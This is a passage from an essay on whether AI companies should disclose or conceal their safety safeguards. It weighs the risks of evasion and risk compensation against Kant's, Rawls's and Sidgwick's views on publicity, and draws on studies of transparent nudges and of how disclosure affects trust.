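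Notifying users when a safeguard activates makes evasion easier, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. Notices could also increase risk compensation by reassuring people that the system catches danger, or reduce it by reminding them of the danger. People might also take the absence of a notice as a sign that nothing is wrong.

| Arrangement | Limits evasion | Limits the offset |
|---|---|---|
| **Access for auditors only** | Yes, unless it leaks | Yes for users; for developers only if someone acts on the findings |
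| **Public notice without details** | Often | Probably not |
| **Notice on activation** | No, and it may help attackers | Unclear |
| **Publication without promotion** | Very little | Yes, while few users read it |

Companies mostly defend secrecy with arguments about attackers and rivals, and those arguments support the first two arrangements. Someone worried about careless users should prefer auditor access or quiet publication. For an ordinary safety feature that nobody wants to attack, quiet publication also means the company never has to refuse a question.

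### The publicity condition

Even if hiding a safeguard prevents accidents, it may wrong the people it protects. Philosophers have often tested policies with a publicity condition, which requires that a policy could be stated openly to the people it affects.

Immanuel Kant proposed a version of the publicity test in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is unjust, he argued, if its principle could not be made public without defeating the action's purpose. He reasoned that a plan that has to stay secret because everyone would otherwise resist it must threaten everyone. Passing the test does not prove that a policy is just, because a ruler with enough power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway. Similarly, a company with no serious competitors could publish an unfair restriction without losing many customers.

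A safeguard that works only while unknown seems to fail Kant's test, since announcing it would defeat its purpose. But Kant's explanation of why secrecy indicates injustice is that people would resist an unjust plan, such as one to cheat them, if they knew about it. That doesn't fit this case very well, because drivers who learn that their car is safer than they thought may drive faster but have no obvious reason to object to the protection. The explanation fits much better if the safeguard also restricts the person, as Fable 5's did, because that person might well have resisted.

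Kant added that a policy that needs publicity to succeed is in harmony with both justice and politics. Deposit insurance is a good example because it prevents bank runs only when depositors know about it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes people choosing the basic principles of their society on the assumption that everyone will know them and know that others accept them. A society that meets this publicity condition doesn't depend on its members misunderstanding how it works. The condition covers the principles behind major institutions, not every decision taken under them, so it doesn't require the police to publish the location of every speed camera. A general practice of keeping people ignorant so that they behave better is harder to reconcile with the condition, especially if AI companies come to provide something as important as banking or roads.

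The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick defended secrecy in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on everyone's happiness, and an action can have good effects if done secretly but bad ones if done openly. Sidgwick concluded that it could sometimes be right to do in secret, or recommend in private, what it would be wrong to advocate in public. He noticed the awkward consequence that this opinion should itself be kept fairly quiet. Bernard Williams later called this attitude "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it seems to suit an elite that manages people who don't share its reasons.

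Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick's position in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They argue that whether an action is right is separate from whether anyone should recommend it publicly. If secrecy leads to the best outcome, a publicity condition would sometimes require people to choose a worse one. On this view, a company should say nothing about a safeguard if its silence would save lives.

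The utilitarian argument for secrecy holds only if hiding a safeguard really does lead to better outcomes. To judge that, a company has to estimate how much people would offset the safeguard if they knew about it, whether the secret will last and how much harm discovery would do. The company also has a commercial interest in the answer, and secrecy keeps others from correcting its mistakes. A utilitarian can accept that secrecy is sometimes right and still want a rule that prevents companies from making that decision alone.

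Institutions can also be open about keeping secrets. Dennis Thompson, in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), argues that citizens should be able to decide publicly which kinds of secrets are justified, even if they can't know each secret. New Zealanders don't need to know where speed cameras are to debate whether the police should hide them. Participants in a blinded medical trial agree in advance not to know whether they are getting the drug. A company could likewise announce that it may add safeguards without describing them, provided an independent auditor confirms that they help the people concerned.

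Whether secrecy still helps once people know the general rule depends on what they infer from it. In the earlier example, where the original risk is 100 and the safeguard cuts it by 20 percent, complete secrecy leaves a risk of 80 and accurate disclosure leaves 88. If the general rule leads people to expect a 10 percent reduction, the risk is 80 × 1.05, or 84, so half of the gain from secrecy remains. If they expect 30 percent, the risk is 80 × 1.15, or 92, which is higher than if the company had disclosed everything.

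This seems the most defensible form of hiding, though it doesn't answer every objection. Trial participants sign a consent form, can leave when they like and usually learn afterwards what they received, whereas someone who accepts a chatbot's terms of use without reading them has not agreed to very much. People may also want accurate information about their own safety so that they can decide how much risk to take, even if they choose more than a company would like. A driver who uses better brakes to get home sooner has offset some of the added safety, but may have good reasons for doing so.

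### Whether influence survives disclosure

The ethical problem would be smaller if hidden influences usually kept working after disclosure. Researchers have tested this with nudges, which steer people by the way a choice is presented, without forbidding any option. A common nudge is a default, the option people get if they do nothing. Critics have objected that defaults work because people don't notice them.

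Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked people to fill in a hypothetical document about the medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. Some received a form with treatment to prolong life already selected, while others received one with treatment to keep them comfortable selected. The researchers told participants about the default either before they chose or afterwards, with a chance to change their answers. The defaults still influenced their choices.

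Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) found much the same with real money in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* In their laboratory experiment, a default amount increased participants' contributions to reducing carbon emissions. Telling some participants that the default might influence them, others its purpose, and others both did not significantly change its effect.

These results are a reason to doubt the claim that a measure will fail unless it stays secret, but they don't show that a safeguard would keep its full effect once people know about it. Learning about a safeguard makes an activity seem less dangerous, which gives people a reason to do more of it. Disclosing a default doesn't make any option safer or more attractive, and following the default is still the easiest thing to do.

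The nudge experiments are more relevant to design. A company worried that users will rely too heavily on a safer chatbot could make careful behaviour the default, for example by showing sources next to medical answers or by requiring approval before an agent deletes files. It could disclose both the safeguard and the default. If the default still influences users after disclosure, it might prevent some of the risk compensation that secrecy is supposed to prevent.

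### Disclosure and trust in AI companies

René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) suggests that the effect of openness on trust depends on how much a company discloses and whether people are already disappointed. Students in an online course graded each other's work, and an algorithm calculated their final marks. Those who got a lower mark than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read an explanation of how it worked. This benefit disappeared when students also saw more detailed information about their marks. For students who got roughly the mark they expected, the amount of explanation did not affect their trust.

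An AI safeguard that blocks a harmless request disappoints people in a similar way. A short explanation may therefore help the people it blocks, while a long system card does little for everyone else. The experiment was fairly small, though, and a disputed mark is a different kind of problem from a company's safety record.

Disclosure can also reduce trust. In 13 experiments for *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for work. But trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the person admitted it. If the same is true of hidden safeguards, a company that considers only the immediate reaction to an announcement will overestimate the case for secrecy.

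Suppose announcing an unpopular safeguard lowers trust in a company by 10 points, while being caught hiding it lowers trust by 30. Secrecy then loses less trust on average only if the chance of discovery is below one in three. That chance could easily be higher for a safeguard in a widely used AI model, because thousands of researchers test the model and employees may leave for a rival. It is probably much lower for a minor filter that rarely activates.

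Neither experiment measured trust in an AI company's safety work, so they can only suggest what might happen. Whether trust rises is also the wrong test of disclosure. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 lectures *A Question of Trust* that people should aim to trust those who deserve it, and that publishing more information doesn't automatically help them do this. METR's statement about redactions may have made some readers trust Anthropic less, but it gave them a better idea of what they could check.

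Because of risk compensation, greater trust has drawbacks as well as benefits. If users trust a company more after it describes its safeguards, they may check its model's answers less often. A company that admits a weakness may lose some trust but make its users more careful.
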